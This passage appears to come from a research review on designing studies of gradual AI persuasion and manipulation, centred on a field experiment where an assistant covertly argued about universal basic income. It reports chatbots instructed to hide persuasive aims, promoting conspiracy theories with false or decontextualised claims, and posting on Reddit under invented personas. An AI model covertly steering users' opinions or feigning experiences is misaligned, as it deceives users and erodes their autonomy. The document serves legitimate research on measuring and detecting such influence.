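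Subtracting the comparison group's results removes the effect of any survey habit that both groups share equally, but not the effect of a habit that the treatment changes. For example, people with a dull chatbot may start clicking through the questions sooner.

### The missing experiment

None of these trials repeatedly pushed people towards one fixed position and compared them with people on the same schedule who weren't pushed. Carrillo and colleagues came closest to the schedule such a trial needs. They assigned each participant one of three topics (climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation) and one of four language models. Each participant had four ten-turn conversations on that topic, a week apart.

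Participants mostly stayed near their original convictions, which Carrillo and colleagues call longitudinal inertia. But every group talked to an AI about its topic, and the methods section doesn't describe assigning the models a fixed side to argue. After each session, people rated the strength of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their views. Neither question measures a person's position on the issue, and people may be poor judges of how much they have been persuaded.

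The results also don't exclude a slow drift. The typical rating moved by about 10 points between sessions, counting moves in either direction, and a steady push of 2 points a week could easily go unnoticed among shifts of that size. Carrillo and colleagues also found that people stayed closer to their earlier answers than they would have in randomly shuffled data, but that would be true of almost any stable opinion. The final sample came from the 814 people who finished, out of 2,545 invited. *Talk2AI* (2026), the accompanying dataset paper, links the conversations to ratings from every session, so other researchers can look for small trends in one direction, though they would still have no comparison group that wasn't exposed to persuasion.

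The political half of the trial by Kirk and colleagues repeated goal-directed persuasion, but participants picked from a menu of policies, so the design is poorly suited to showing whether one opinion keeps shifting. Velez and colleagues kept to a single policy for eight weeks, but relied on it coming up in everyday use. People assigned to hidden persuasion averaged only 1.2 conversations in which the assistant argued its side. Scheduled sessions could provide ten times as many.

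The missing experiment on open persuasion need not be large. Suppose a new trial held four conversations, one a week, each with the 8.8-point effect reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. If each effect dropped to 3.2 points within a week and stayed there, people persuaded every week would finish 9.6 points ahead of people persuaded only in the last session. If each effect instead faded steadily to 3.2 points over a month, the gap would be about 17 points.

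With a standard deviation of 25 points, about 110 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the smaller of those differences. If later conversations added only half as much, the trial would need about 430 per group. Detecting subtle or hidden influence would take far more people, but a trial of open persuasion could first show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up at all.

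## Placing hidden influence in an assistant people use every day

When researchers schedule persuasive conversations, they decide in advance how much influence each person receives, whereas in everyday use that depends on what people ask about. Velez and colleagues built an assistant, recruited thousands of people to use it for ordinary purposes, and then had it argue for a position without telling the users. Because the aim was hidden, the experiment tests manipulation in the strict sense. It comes closer to a test of slow manipulation than any trial with scheduled sessions.

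### Four weeks of ordinary use, then eight of influence

In the summer of 2026, the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The platform worked much like ChatGPT, with web search, file uploads, voice and a phone version. It ran on two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another assistant could import a file from it describing their preferences.

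For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do weekly tasks on the platform, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. The tasks were meant to get participants used to the assistant before the main experiment. Average trust in it rose only slightly over the month, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

The topic was universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular cash payments to everyone with no conditions attached. Velez and colleagues chose it because few Americans hold firm views on it and because conversations about jobs, money or automation offer natural openings to mention it. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks:

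- In the hidden persuasion group (1,422 people), the assistant argued against each person's existing view of UBI when the conversation offered an opening.
- In the control group (1,106 people), the assistant was unmodified.
- In the open persuasion group (632 people), the assistant was also unmodified, but at the very end each person had one conversation with a separate chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI.

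The hidden instruction told the model to bring up UBI briefly, at most once in a conversation, and to leave it out if it didn't fit. A second model checked each mention and removed some that seemed forced. For people who started out neutral, the model argued for a randomly chosen side.

Participants in all three groups earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, and a weekly survey included one question about UBI. The final survey asked three questions about UBI before and after a short chat. The open persuasion group had its persuasive conversation in this chat, while the other two groups chatted about autumn. About 81% of each group answered the final survey, so uneven dropout is not a serious worry.

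### A tenth of the effect of one conversation

| Outcome | Hidden persuasion, eight weeks | Open persuasion, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the side argued | +0.034 SD (95% interval 0.00 to 0.07) | +0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Hypothetical vote on a $1,500 monthly payment | +1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | +21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |
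| "Trying to persuade me" | +0.13 SD | +1.55 SD |
| "Felt biased" | +0.12 SD | +1.28 SD |

The hidden effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Velez and colleagues had preregistered a one-sided test, which checks only for movement in the expected direction, and the result passes it (p = 0.025). A two-sided test would put it right at the usual 0.05 threshold. The study was still precise enough to rule out an average effect much above 0.07 SD, partly because the researchers had surveyed participants repeatedly beforehand.

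The last two rows compare ratings of the assistant or chatbot from people it had tried to persuade with ratings from the control group. Hidden persuasion was much harder to notice than open persuasion, but it was also weaker by about the same factor, so the two were about equally noticeable per unit of opinion change.

People in the hidden persuasion group were also less willing to keep using the assistant and to recommend it (0.11 SD for each). But they trusted it about as much as other participants and sent about as many messages during the eight weeks. The researchers take the drop in willingness as a sign that a company using hidden persuasion would lose customers. That may be right, but the evidence is what participants said they would do, and the study had paid them to keep coming back.

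### Receiving a message and accepting it

For a message to change someone's mind, the person has to receive it and then accept it. This distinction comes from the political scientist John Zaller's 1992 book on public opinion, and Chen and colleagues applied it to chatbots before the field experiment. In its simplest form:

average effect = share of people who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it

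A single-session study pays people to have the conversation, so nearly all of them are exposed to the message. Its result is a fair estimate of the message's effect on those participants, but it overstates the effect among people who could ignore the message.

Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the first term by running a Meta advertising campaign that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 (under 1%) had a conversation in which they made at least two statements. If each of those conversations had the lasting effect found in the team's survey experiment, about 5 percentage points, the average effect across everyone who saw the advert would be about 0.04 points.

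In the field experiment, assigning people to hidden persuasion raised by 51 percentage points their chance of having at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. Dividing the intent-to-treat effect of 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives a complier effect of 0.068 SD (95% interval 0.00 to 0.14), the estimated effect on people who received the persuasion because they were assigned to it.

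The calculation assumes that assignment affected opinions only through these conversations. But the assistant sometimes mentioned UBI without clearly arguing its side. If those mentions also changed minds, the estimated complier effect is somewhat too high.

Either way, most of the gap between hidden and open persuasion arose after people received the message. Some people never received it, which cut the average effect roughly in half, but even among those who did, the effect was only about a fifth of the 0.36 SD produced by an open conversation.

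Length is one likely reason. The sentences naming UBI totaled a median of 54 words in a hidden conversation and 212 in an open one. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, traced much of AI's advantage over skilled human persuaders to how much information it can deliver quickly. When they limited an AI to human speed and human-length messages, coached experts could match it. An assistant that adds only a sentence or two about UBI while helping with a budget loses most of that advantage.

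Timing also affects the comparison. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, but someone's last hidden exposure might have been weeks before the final survey. In the earlier follow-up studies of policy attitudes, between 36% and 57% of a conversation's effect remained after about a month. If the open conversation's effect had faded that much before the researchers measured it, it would have been four to six times the hidden effect instead of ten. Some of the immediate effect may also have been politeness, which is less likely with hidden persuasion because most people didn't know what answer the researchers wanted.

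### A hidden aim with a guaranteed topic

A pilot on the same platform separates the effect of the hidden aim from the effect of the lack of exposure. In late July, before the UBI experiment, Velez and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of two versions of the assistant. If social media came up, one version argued that it was good for mental health, while the other gave a balanced account. Neither disclosed its instructions. The researchers then paid participants to discuss social media, so nearly everyone who did the task had a relevant conversation.

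| Time since the first measurement | Difference between the two versions |
|---|---|
| None (during the pilot) | 0.17 SD |
| 3 weeks | 0.10 SD |
| 5 to 8 weeks | 0.06 to 0.08 SD |
| 9 weeks | 0.03 SD, not significant |

The first effect, 0.168 SD in the main analysis, is about five times the effect of hidden persuasion on UBI. So hiding the aim doesn't by itself make persuasion ineffective, at least when people are steered towards the topic. The comparison was also demanding, because the other group heard the arguments both for and against social media.

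About 60% of the effect, or 0.101 SD, remained three weeks later. If the effect faded at a constant rate, its half-life was about four weeks. The later measurements fit this, but each has a margin of error of about 0.08 SD, so they also fit a quick drop followed by a long plateau. The most durable change was in what people believed about the evidence. After eight weeks, those who had used the one-sided assistant still agreed less, by about 0.1 SD, that scientists consider social media harmful.

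The pilot was not preregistered, and between 52% and 66% of participants answered each survey. Unlike the main experiment, it still provides an estimate of how long covert influence lasts in people who were definitely exposed to it. If 60% of the effect remains after three weeks, about 84% is retained each week. In the accumulation equation, this limits the total effect to roughly six times the weekly push. Eight weekly conversations like the one in the pilot would add up to about 0.8 SD if each worked as well as the first.

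That figure is almost certainly too high, since people would tire of the arguments and some would become suspicious. But even a quarter of it would be six times the effect that eight weeks of hidden persuasion had on people's views of UBI. The main experiment didn't test anything like this schedule.

### Could it have detected accumulation?

Velez and colleagues report no clear sign that the effect grew over the eight weeks. In seven weekly surveys, the difference between the hidden persuasion group and the others ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD and was never significant. The surveys were too imprecise to detect a slow effect of the size that seems to have occurred, so these results don't rule one out.

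Each weekly estimate had a margin of error of nearly 0.04 SD, so an effect that rose linearly from zero to 0.034 SD would have stayed within that margin throughout. The weekly surveys make a large effect unlikely, because even the highest estimate is hard to reconcile with a true value much above 0.06 SD. But they can't distinguish a small effect that grew from one that appeared and then stayed constant.

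Participants also saw very little persuasion whose effects could accumulate. People whose assistant was assigned to argue for UBI averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, out of roughly 65, and those whose assistant was assigned to argue against it averaged 1.8. Counting only conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side, the average was 1.2, and more than half the group had none. Multiplying the average number of mentions by their median length suggests that a participant read something like 120 words about UBI in eight weeks, fewer than in one open conversation.

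The exposures also came late. After five weeks, only a third of the hidden persuasion group had encountered the topic, though the researchers had expected nearly everyone to. They then added an economics story to the platform's daily news digest and, a week later, suggested conversation topics about money and the economy. These changes raised the share to 60%. The researchers estimated that reaching 60% without them would have taken another 11 weeks.

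All three groups saw the new features, so the comparison between them remains fair. But nearly half of the people who ever encountered the topic first did so in the last three weeks, so for them the study lasted three weeks at most. The features also made the experiment less like ordinary use because they nudged people towards the topic.

The researchers also tested for accumulation by checking whether a greater number of persuasive conversations had a larger effect. To avoid comparing people who had chosen to talk about different things, they replayed each person's conversations from before the experiment under the hidden instruction and counted how often the assistant would have raised UBI. The third of people with the highest counts went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third. The effect on opinion was no larger in the top third.

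This is a clever design, but it had little chance of finding a dose effect here. If influence were strictly proportional to the number of persuasive conversations, an overall effect of 0.034 SD from 1.2 conversations would mean about 0.03 SD per conversation. The top and bottom thirds differed by about one conversation, so the expected difference between them is also about 0.03 SD. Each group had some 850 people, and each group's estimate has a margin of error of around 0.06 SD. Velez and colleagues present the result under the heading that more of the dose "did not produce a larger effect", which is true of the estimates but isn't evidence that a larger dose would not have a larger effect.

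The most interesting evidence on accumulation is an analysis the researchers added afterwards. The effect was 0.099 SD among the 24% of people who had a conversation with an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 SD among everyone who had one in the previous seven days. The group sizes imply an effect of roughly 0.04 SD for people whose latest opening was between one and seven days earlier, and slightly below zero for people who had none that week.

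If the influence of these brief mentions faded within days, an assistant would have to keep repeating them just to maintain their effect. Influence would then accumulate much less easily than the retention in the pilot suggests. However, the pattern is weak evidence. The groups are small, the researchers warn against reading the estimates causally, and people who had recently talked about money had probably also encountered the topic more often over the whole eight weeks.

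Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks after the first one ended, but they cancelled it because the effect was so small. The decision is understandable given the cost, but it means nobody knows whether the hidden effect faded, lasted or grew. The cancelled survey would also have shown how much of the open conversation's 0.36 SD effect remained, which would have made the comparison between hidden and open influence much fairer.

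### Is the low dose the finding?

Velez and colleagues argue that the low dose is the experiment's main result, not a reason to dismiss it. They picked a topic with many natural openings, tested the instruction on real messages, paid people to chat and eventually changed the platform to produce more openings, but exposure stayed low. A company that quietly changed its assistant's instructions would have the same problem, and it wouldn't be paying its users to talk.

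Conversations on most other political subjects would be even rarer. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform and everyday money and work in another 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. Only about 0.7% concerned the 2026 midterm elections, although the experiment ran in the two months before the campaign's final stretch. To exert more influence, an assistant would have to raise politics unprompted or argue harder, and the researchers expect users would notice.

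This account is convincing for political persuasion by a cautious assistant, but less so for everything a persuasive assistant could do, because a shortage of openings only partly explains the low dose. The researchers classified an average of about 18 conversations per participant as having an opening for UBI during the eight weeks, and the assistant mentioned UBI in 11% of them. A less restrained version could have delivered several times the dose by using more of those openings, though this would have raised suspicion by an unknown amount.

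The results for each direction of argument also hint that delivery mattered. The assistant raised UBI more often, and argued more directly, when it was arguing in favour. Among people it argued towards UBI, the hidden effect was 0.057 SD, about a quarter of the open conversation's effect on similar people. Among people it argued away from UBI, the hidden effect was 0.022 SD, about a twentieth of the open conversation's effect on similar people. The difference between the two hidden effects could be due to chance.

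Topics also differ in how often they come up. An assistant that steered people towards a brand, a treatment or a habit of consulting it first would have chances to do so in the questions people already ask every day. Researchers can learn little about those cases from studying UBI, because in them each reply could carry some influence and the user has asked for a recommendation. A general political slant would also have more chances to appear than one limited to UBI, but Velez and colleagues point out that it would alter answers to many questions, so outside auditors could detect it more easily by sending the same prompts over time.

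The influence in the experiment came from an added instruction, but a developer could instead train a model to persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that such training makes models more persuasive in open conversations. No one has tested whether it would also help a model that is limited to a passing remark.

Familiarity might matter too, but it had little chance to affect the results of this experiment. Participants had used the assistant for only about a month before the influence began, and they knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information. Those who trusted the platform beforehand moved more than those who didn't (0.060 SD compared with 0.021), but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.38). The effect was also larger among the heaviest users, though most subgroup estimates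 were too uncertain to tell apart. No group heard a sustained argument about UBI from the assistant it had been using for weeks, because the open conversation took place with a separate chatbot inside the survey. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a trusted assistant would be more persuasive than an unfamiliar one.

In tests on messages from the warm-up month, the hidden instruction led the assistant to raise UBI in 23% to 30% of conversations, but in live use it did so in only 3.4%. One possible reason is that the test messages came from weeks when participants were being paid to do set tasks, including looking up economic data. A two-week pilot of the hidden instruction with a few hundred people and no set tasks would have revealed the problem before the main experiment, and researchers planning a similar study could run one.

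### Why laboratory persuasion is hard to find in the wild

The field experiment bears on a wider disagreement about how much chatbots influence people outside the laboratory. If chatbots can out-argue professional persuaders in laboratory studies, their influence should be visible in elections by now, but several writers have looked for it and found little evidence.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts the laboratory results and argues that persuading people is the "easy" part, while getting their attention and changing views they already hold are harder. Simon doesn't discuss manipulation, but the difficulty of getting people's attention would limit that too.

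Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in the US midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, about 90% of it Republican money, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. Some campaigns also used chatbots to text with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a chatbot used for Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia. Tadepalli writes that one campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

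The reply rate is the most useful of these figures. At that rate, contacting 100,000 voters would produce about 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. The people in those long conversations may have received more persuasion than anyone in a typical experiment, but even a large effect on them would be undetectable in the results for all 100,000. Together with the advertising test by Chen and colleagues, the reply rate suggests that under 2% of people accept an unsolicited invitation to talk politics with a machine.

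The election results show much less. Polls can miss by four points for many reasons, and a miss of that size would hide the one-point shift estimated for hidden persuasion in the field experiment. Mass-produced adverts are also a poor test of what chatbots do in conversation. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models, in which none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far their content spread. These operations were caught, so they may not be typical. They also seem to have failed to attract an audience in the first place, since some were replying to their own posts because nobody else did.

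Cost estimates have added to the confusion because chatbots can look cheaper or more expensive than adverts depending on the assumptions used. Chen and colleagues calculated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 for each voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, and Simon cites this as a sign that persuasion has become very cheap. The calculation assumes that chatbots work as well in the world as they do in a survey experiment, but that video adverts work only 1% as well. That was the lowest guess among 12 experts the team consulted. The median guess, 14%, would lower the cost of persuading a voter by advert to about $7. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions are uncertain.

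An assistant that people use every day seems to avoid the attention problem only for subjects its users want to discuss. In the field experiment, users came to the assistant about eight times a week, but it still had few chances to discuss UBI. Evidence from campaigns is therefore of little use for judging influence on subjects that users bring up themselves, such as their health or their relationships.

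Experiments may also understate what AI can do. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, mostly sides with the sceptics, and rates AI persuasion, broadly defined, somewhere between an average person and an average professional. But laboratory researchers, unlike real manipulators, have to behave ethically. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments written by GPT-4o, the model ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers. When researchers from Zurich secretly let the same model post on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, its accounts, whose personas included a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, reached the 98th percentile.

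One percentile comes from ratings of quality and the other from how often users said they had changed their minds, so the two measure different things. Participants in the Reddit study had also asked to hear the other side, so it provides no evidence about how often people would receive a message. It does suggest that a persuader can influence whether people accept a message more than an experiment with honest arguments would reveal. The hidden assistant in the field experiment concealed its aim, but it did not claim to have been through the same experiences as its users.

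## Choosing measures that can register gradual change

In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The average would move that far if one person in 20 went up one point and the other 19 gave the same answer as before. Slow effects may often be this small at any one wave, so a study's choice of questions can determine whether it finds them. The choice also limits which kinds of change it could find, because people can keep the same opinion while becoming surer of it, starting to act on it, or consulting the assistant more often.

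### What to ask, and when

The trial by Kirk and colleagues is a good model for the schedule. Participants used three sliders to rate the chatbot after each conversation, and rated seven statements about attachment on Fridays. The long scales of loneliness, social connection, mood and wellbeing, 23 questions in all, came only before and after the month. A persuasion study could adapt the pattern:

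| When | What to measure |
|---|---|
| After each session | Two or three quick ratings of the conversation, plus the transcript |
| Every week | The target opinion among several unrelated ones, how sure people are of it, and how much they rely on the assistant |
| Start and end | Fuller scales, a short written statement of the person's view, and a decision with a real cost |
| End only | Whether people noticed that the assistant had an aim |

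Session ratings have to be short because people answer them dozens of times. Asking attitude questions weekly is a compromise, because people who are asked every day can easily remember yesterday's answer and repeat it, which hides drift.

Researchers need to measure certainty with a separate question and keep the wording of every question the same in every wave. Ibrahim and colleagues had to drop their baseline question about advice-seeking from the main analysis because it covered AI chatbots in general, while the weekly version covered the participant's own chatbot.

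### One question or several

A five-point question can fail to register a small change in someone's opinion because its steps are coarse. A woman whose support rises from 3.6 to 3.9 will tick 4 both times. Across thousands of people, a few will move from one answer to the next and the average will still shift, so noise is usually the bigger problem. People misread questions or answer them in a bad mood, and the next week they answer differently without having changed their minds.

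Averaging several questions cancels much of this noise. Suppose an assistant shifts people's underlying opinion by 0.10 SD, and answers to any one question correlate at only 0.5 from one wave to the next. The hypothetical example below assumes that opinions are otherwise stable, that each question has independent errors, and that the analysis adjusts for starting answers.

| Questions in the index | Correlation between waves | Chance of detecting the shift with 500 people per group |
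|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 54% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 93% |

These correlations are realistic. *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) describes an experiment on door-to-door canvassing about abortion in which single questions had an average correlation of 0.5 between waves and an index of several questions reached 0.9. With the index, starting answers predicted 81% of the variation in later answers, compared with 25% for a single question, which cuts the sample a study needs by about three-quarters.

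Asking several questions helps less when answers to a single question are already steady. Velez and colleagues asked one question about UBI each week and three at the end. The published standard errors suggest that the weekly estimates were about as precise as the final one (0.017 to 0.020 SD, compared with 0.018). Their analysis also used six measurements of each person's view taken before the influence began. Researchers can check how steady answers are by asking a pilot group the same question twice, a week apart, with no persuasion in between.

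An index can also dilute a narrow effect. The three UBI questions covered the general idea, a specific payment of $1,500 a month, and whether everyone should have enough to live on. If an assistant persuaded people only that $1,500 was too much, answers to the other two questions might not change. Researchers should therefore report results for each question alongside the index. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Indices* lists several ways to combine questions, from simple averages to factor analysis, which weights questions by how strongly they reflect a shared underlying trait. Choosing a simple average before seeing the data leaves researchers the least room to pick the version that gives the best result.

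### Opinions and actions can part ways

Even a precise measure of opinion may be a poor guide to what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two studies with 14,779 UK adults. Participants talked for about seven minutes with a chatbot that either urged them to sign a real petition, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to pig welfare, or discussed something non-political. To sign, they had to visit a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive campaign updates. Only people who completed every step were counted as signing. The studies tested persuasion rather than manipulation, though the chatbot was told not to reveal its aim.

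The conversations raised the petition-signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. They also raised support for the petitions, by 0.15 SD in the second study. But the versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most did not collect the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first study and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second, and neither differed significantly from zero.

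Those correlations compare versions of the chatbot, not individual people. With only 15 data points, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5. Differences between the strategies make the result more convincing. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model mix all the strategies. The effects also appeared in different people, with attitudes moving mainly among those who did not already support the petition and signing rising mainly among those who did.

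A study that measures only attitudes could therefore find no change for months while an assistant turned existing agreement into donations, purchases or votes. It could also record growing support that nobody acts on, or rank the more dangerous of two assistants as the safer one. The experiment by Velez and colleagues has this limitation. Its assistant argued against the existing view of every participant who had one, so the experiment could test for conversion but not mobilisation, and the only vote it recorded was a survey answer.

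Actions that demand something of participants, such as signing a petition, are hard to measure repeatedly because people sign a given petition only once. One solution is to offer each person the petition once, in a randomly chosen week. If the gap in signing rates between influenced and uninfluenced people is larger among those offered the petition in week eight than among those offered it in week two, the effect has grown.

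### Reliance and the words people use

Kirk and colleagues measured reliance by averaging answers to two statements. The answers correlated at 0.69, so combining them reduces noise. But one statement was about using the chatbot's information or advice, which is sensible when the advice is good, so researchers can't tell from a rising score whether the assistant deserved the trust.

*Tailored to you* added a task that comes closer to measuring misplaced trust. Participants had to suggest unusual uses for a household object, believing that their bonus depended partly on how plausible the suggestions were. Some of the AI's suggestions were impossible, and the researchers measured how often participants accepted them. Participants did the task only after the fifth session, so the researchers could compare groups but couldn't tell whether reliance had grown. Later studies could repeat the task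 at every wave, using a new object each time.

Transcripts let researchers measure every session without asking participants extra questions. In the same study, transcripts showed that people disclosed more about themselves over time to a chatbot with memory, a change that their own ratings did not show. Researchers could also count how often people mention a friend's advice or present the assistant's argument as their own. Because an assistant's questions shape the replies, the fairest comparison uses an identical opening question in several sessions. One fixed version of a language model should score all the replies at the end, in random order, with the week and group hidden.

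People's writing outside the conversation is also a useful measure. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued for or against it. In the fourth, participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it.

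Five language models scored each post's stance. Their scores matched a human coder's on the direction of the stance 87% of the time and differed from the coder's by an average of 11 points on a 100-point scale. Such scores are too imprecise to track one person's gradual drift, but random errors of this size would largely cancel out when averaged over a large group.

Here too, willingness to act changed differently from belief. Most of the models moved private belief about as far towards the theory as away from it. But the proportion of people willing to share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after arguments against it, and rose by no more than 9 points after arguments for it with any of the four models tested. The posts were hypothetical, so this is evidence about intentions.

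### Was it manipulation?

A change in any of these measures could come from honest argument. Coding the assistant's tactics is the most direct check for manipulation, and the DeepMind team did this for individual replies. In studies lasting months, researchers should also total the tactics each user encountered across all conversations.

Coders have to judge what a whole argument implies and leaves out, as well as whether each sentence is true. When Costello and colleagues checked the claims made by OpenAI's standard GPT-4o model, 22.8% of those supporting a conspiracy theory were false, and belief in the theory rose by 11.9 points out of 100. In a later experiment, they told the model to use only accurate information. The share of false claims fell to 5.9%, but belief still rose by 4.6 points. The researchers suggest that the model was misleading people with true facts stripped of context.

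Researchers can also ask users whether they noticed the assistant pursuing an aim. Velez and colleagues placed "felt biased" and "trying to persuade me" among harmless statements, such as whether conversations were easy to follow. People easily notice open and honest persuasion, so a high score alone doesn't indicate manipulation. A changed opinion with a low score is more worrying, but a balanced answer that taught the user something could also produce that result. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, participants rated the chatbot promoting conspiracies as no more biased than the one debunking them, and as more collaborative. Asking about bias or persuasion may itself arouse suspicion, so these questions belong in the final wave, after an open question about what the assistant seemed to be trying to do.

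The third check is whether the change lasts after people learn what happened. In that first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in the conspiracy theory by 13.6 points. Participants then read that the AI might have used false information, and talked to a second chatbot that rebutted the first one's false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. With standard GPT-4o, belief ended 3.2 points below where it had started.

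This is good evidence that people can be talked out of a false belief minutes after acquiring it. It is weaker evidence that the belief depended on deception, because the correction was also a persuasive conversation, and arguing against a theory lowered belief by about 12 points even in people no chatbot had misled. The fourth experiment included a better comparison, in which people who had heard arguments against the theory also had a corrective conversation. Their change of mind persisted afterward, while the beliefs that chatbots had induced by promoting conspiracies did not.

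Nobody has shown that correction works as well on a belief that an assistant has built up over months, which may by then support other beliefs and habits. To test this, researchers could compare a manipulative assistant with an honest one that argues for the same position. At the end, they could tell a random half of each group about the assistant's aim, then ask everyone for their opinion again before the full debriefing. If disclosure reverses more of the opinion change in the manipulated group, concealment probably caused some of that change. Disclosure and rebuttal should be separate steps with a rating after each, a design Costello and colleagues did not use. A later follow-up could check for a sleeper effect.

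### When the survey changes the answers

Panel conditioning is the effect of earlier surveys on later answers. Kraemer (2022) lists three causes: the questions make people reflect, people become more or less willing to give embarrassing answers, and they learn to save effort. People who are saving effort answer faster and tick the same option down a column. Reflection is harder to spot because it looks like a real change of opinion in people nobody tried to influence.

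The evidence suggests that taking repeated surveys doesn't change people's opinions much. *Panel conditioning in difficult attitudinal questions* found that experienced respondents said "don't know" less often than new ones, but their opinions did not differ systematically. The US research organisation NORC surveyed the same panel members almost a year apart and saw no drift towards more extreme or more moderate views. But Kraemer notes that conditioning is most likely when waves are close together, as they would be in a study with weekly surveys.

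Weekly questions could also make the influence itself work better. Someone who has to rate UBI every Friday may start noticing when the assistant mentions it. Comparing influenced people with a control group on the same schedule can't reveal this. The remedy is to add people from both groups who answer only at the end, as in this invented example of average support out of 100:

| | Weekly surveys | Final survey only |
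|---|---|---|
| Influenced | 57 | 54 |
| Not influenced | 52 | 51 |

Among people who weren't influenced, weekly surveys raised support by 1 point. The influence appears to raise support by 5 points with weekly surveys but only 3 without them, and 3 is the better estimate of its effect in everyday life.

The end-only groups have no starting answers to adjust for, so their results are less precise. A single survey at the start is often a reasonable compromise. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) varied the design of six classic political experiments with 13,163 Americans in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, and they recommend measuring opinions both before and after for most such studies. To find out when repeated surveys start to change people's answers, researchers can copy ZPID's *Mechanisms of Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal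 Studies*, which randomly varies both the number of repetitions and the time between them.

Repeated surveys also give participants more chances to guess the study's purpose and answer to please the researchers. If an effect appears only on the most obvious question, or only among people who can say at the end what the study was about, it may come from such guessing. Costello and colleagues argue that guessing can't explain their results, because belief in conspiracies rose while willingness to post about them hardly did. This is only partly convincing, since someone might give a private rating to please a researcher but still be unwilling to post something embarrassing in public.

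Velez and colleagues made their study's purpose harder to guess by mixing the weekly UBI question with questions about other policies. Researchers can go further and measure the outcome in a survey that appears unrelated to the study, which Broockman and colleagues describe as common practice in canvassing experiments.

Finally, people's understanding of the scale can change, a problem known as response shift. Suppose a man rates how well his sister understands him at 6 out of 7. After three weeks with a chatbot that always agrees with him, he gives her a 5 because his standard has risen, although she listens exactly as she did before. Something like this may explain why, in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used the sycophantic chatbot reported lower social satisfaction but did not spend less time with others. The researchers suggest that effortless understanding from AI can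 raise people's standards for human relationships.

Response shift may be occurring when ratings change but counts of specific events don't, or when answers that used to rise and fall together no longer do. To test for it, researchers can ask people at every wave to rate the same invented character, such as a friend who listens for ten minutes and then changes the subject. Because the description stays the same, a lower rating means that people's standards have risen. If the chatbot causes the shift, a control group won't remove the problem, but comparing how the two groups rate the friend can reveal it. In a study of relationships, a higher standard for friends may be the slow effect the researchers are looking for.

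## Sample size, dropout and analysis

In Velez and colleagues' experiment, eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 SD. A simple two-group comparison would need about 13,600 people per group to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small. Velez and colleagues got a borderline result with about a tenth as many, mainly because they had surveyed everyone several times beforehand. The number of people needed to study slow effects depends on design choices like this at least as much as on the size of the effect.

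### How many people a study needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ²/δ²

Here δ is the effect and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, which equals 1 if the effect is measured in SDs. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from 80% power. Detecting an effect of 0.10 SD requires 1,570 people per group, and detecting an effect half that size requires four times as many.

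Three other quantities change the answer. If only a share A of the treated group ever meets the influence, the average effect shrinks to A × δ. If a share R of participants answers the final survey, the study has to start with more people. And if answers before the study correlate with answers at the end (ρ), adjusting for them removes some of the noise. With σ set to 1, the formula becomes

n = 15.7 × (1 − ρ²) / (A² × R × δ²)

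Because A is squared, exposing only half of the treated group quadruples the required sample. In an example from Broockman and colleagues, canvassers reach one in five of the people they try to visit. A 5-point effect on the people they reach becomes a 1-point difference between the groups, so the study needs about 80,000 survey responses instead of 3,200.

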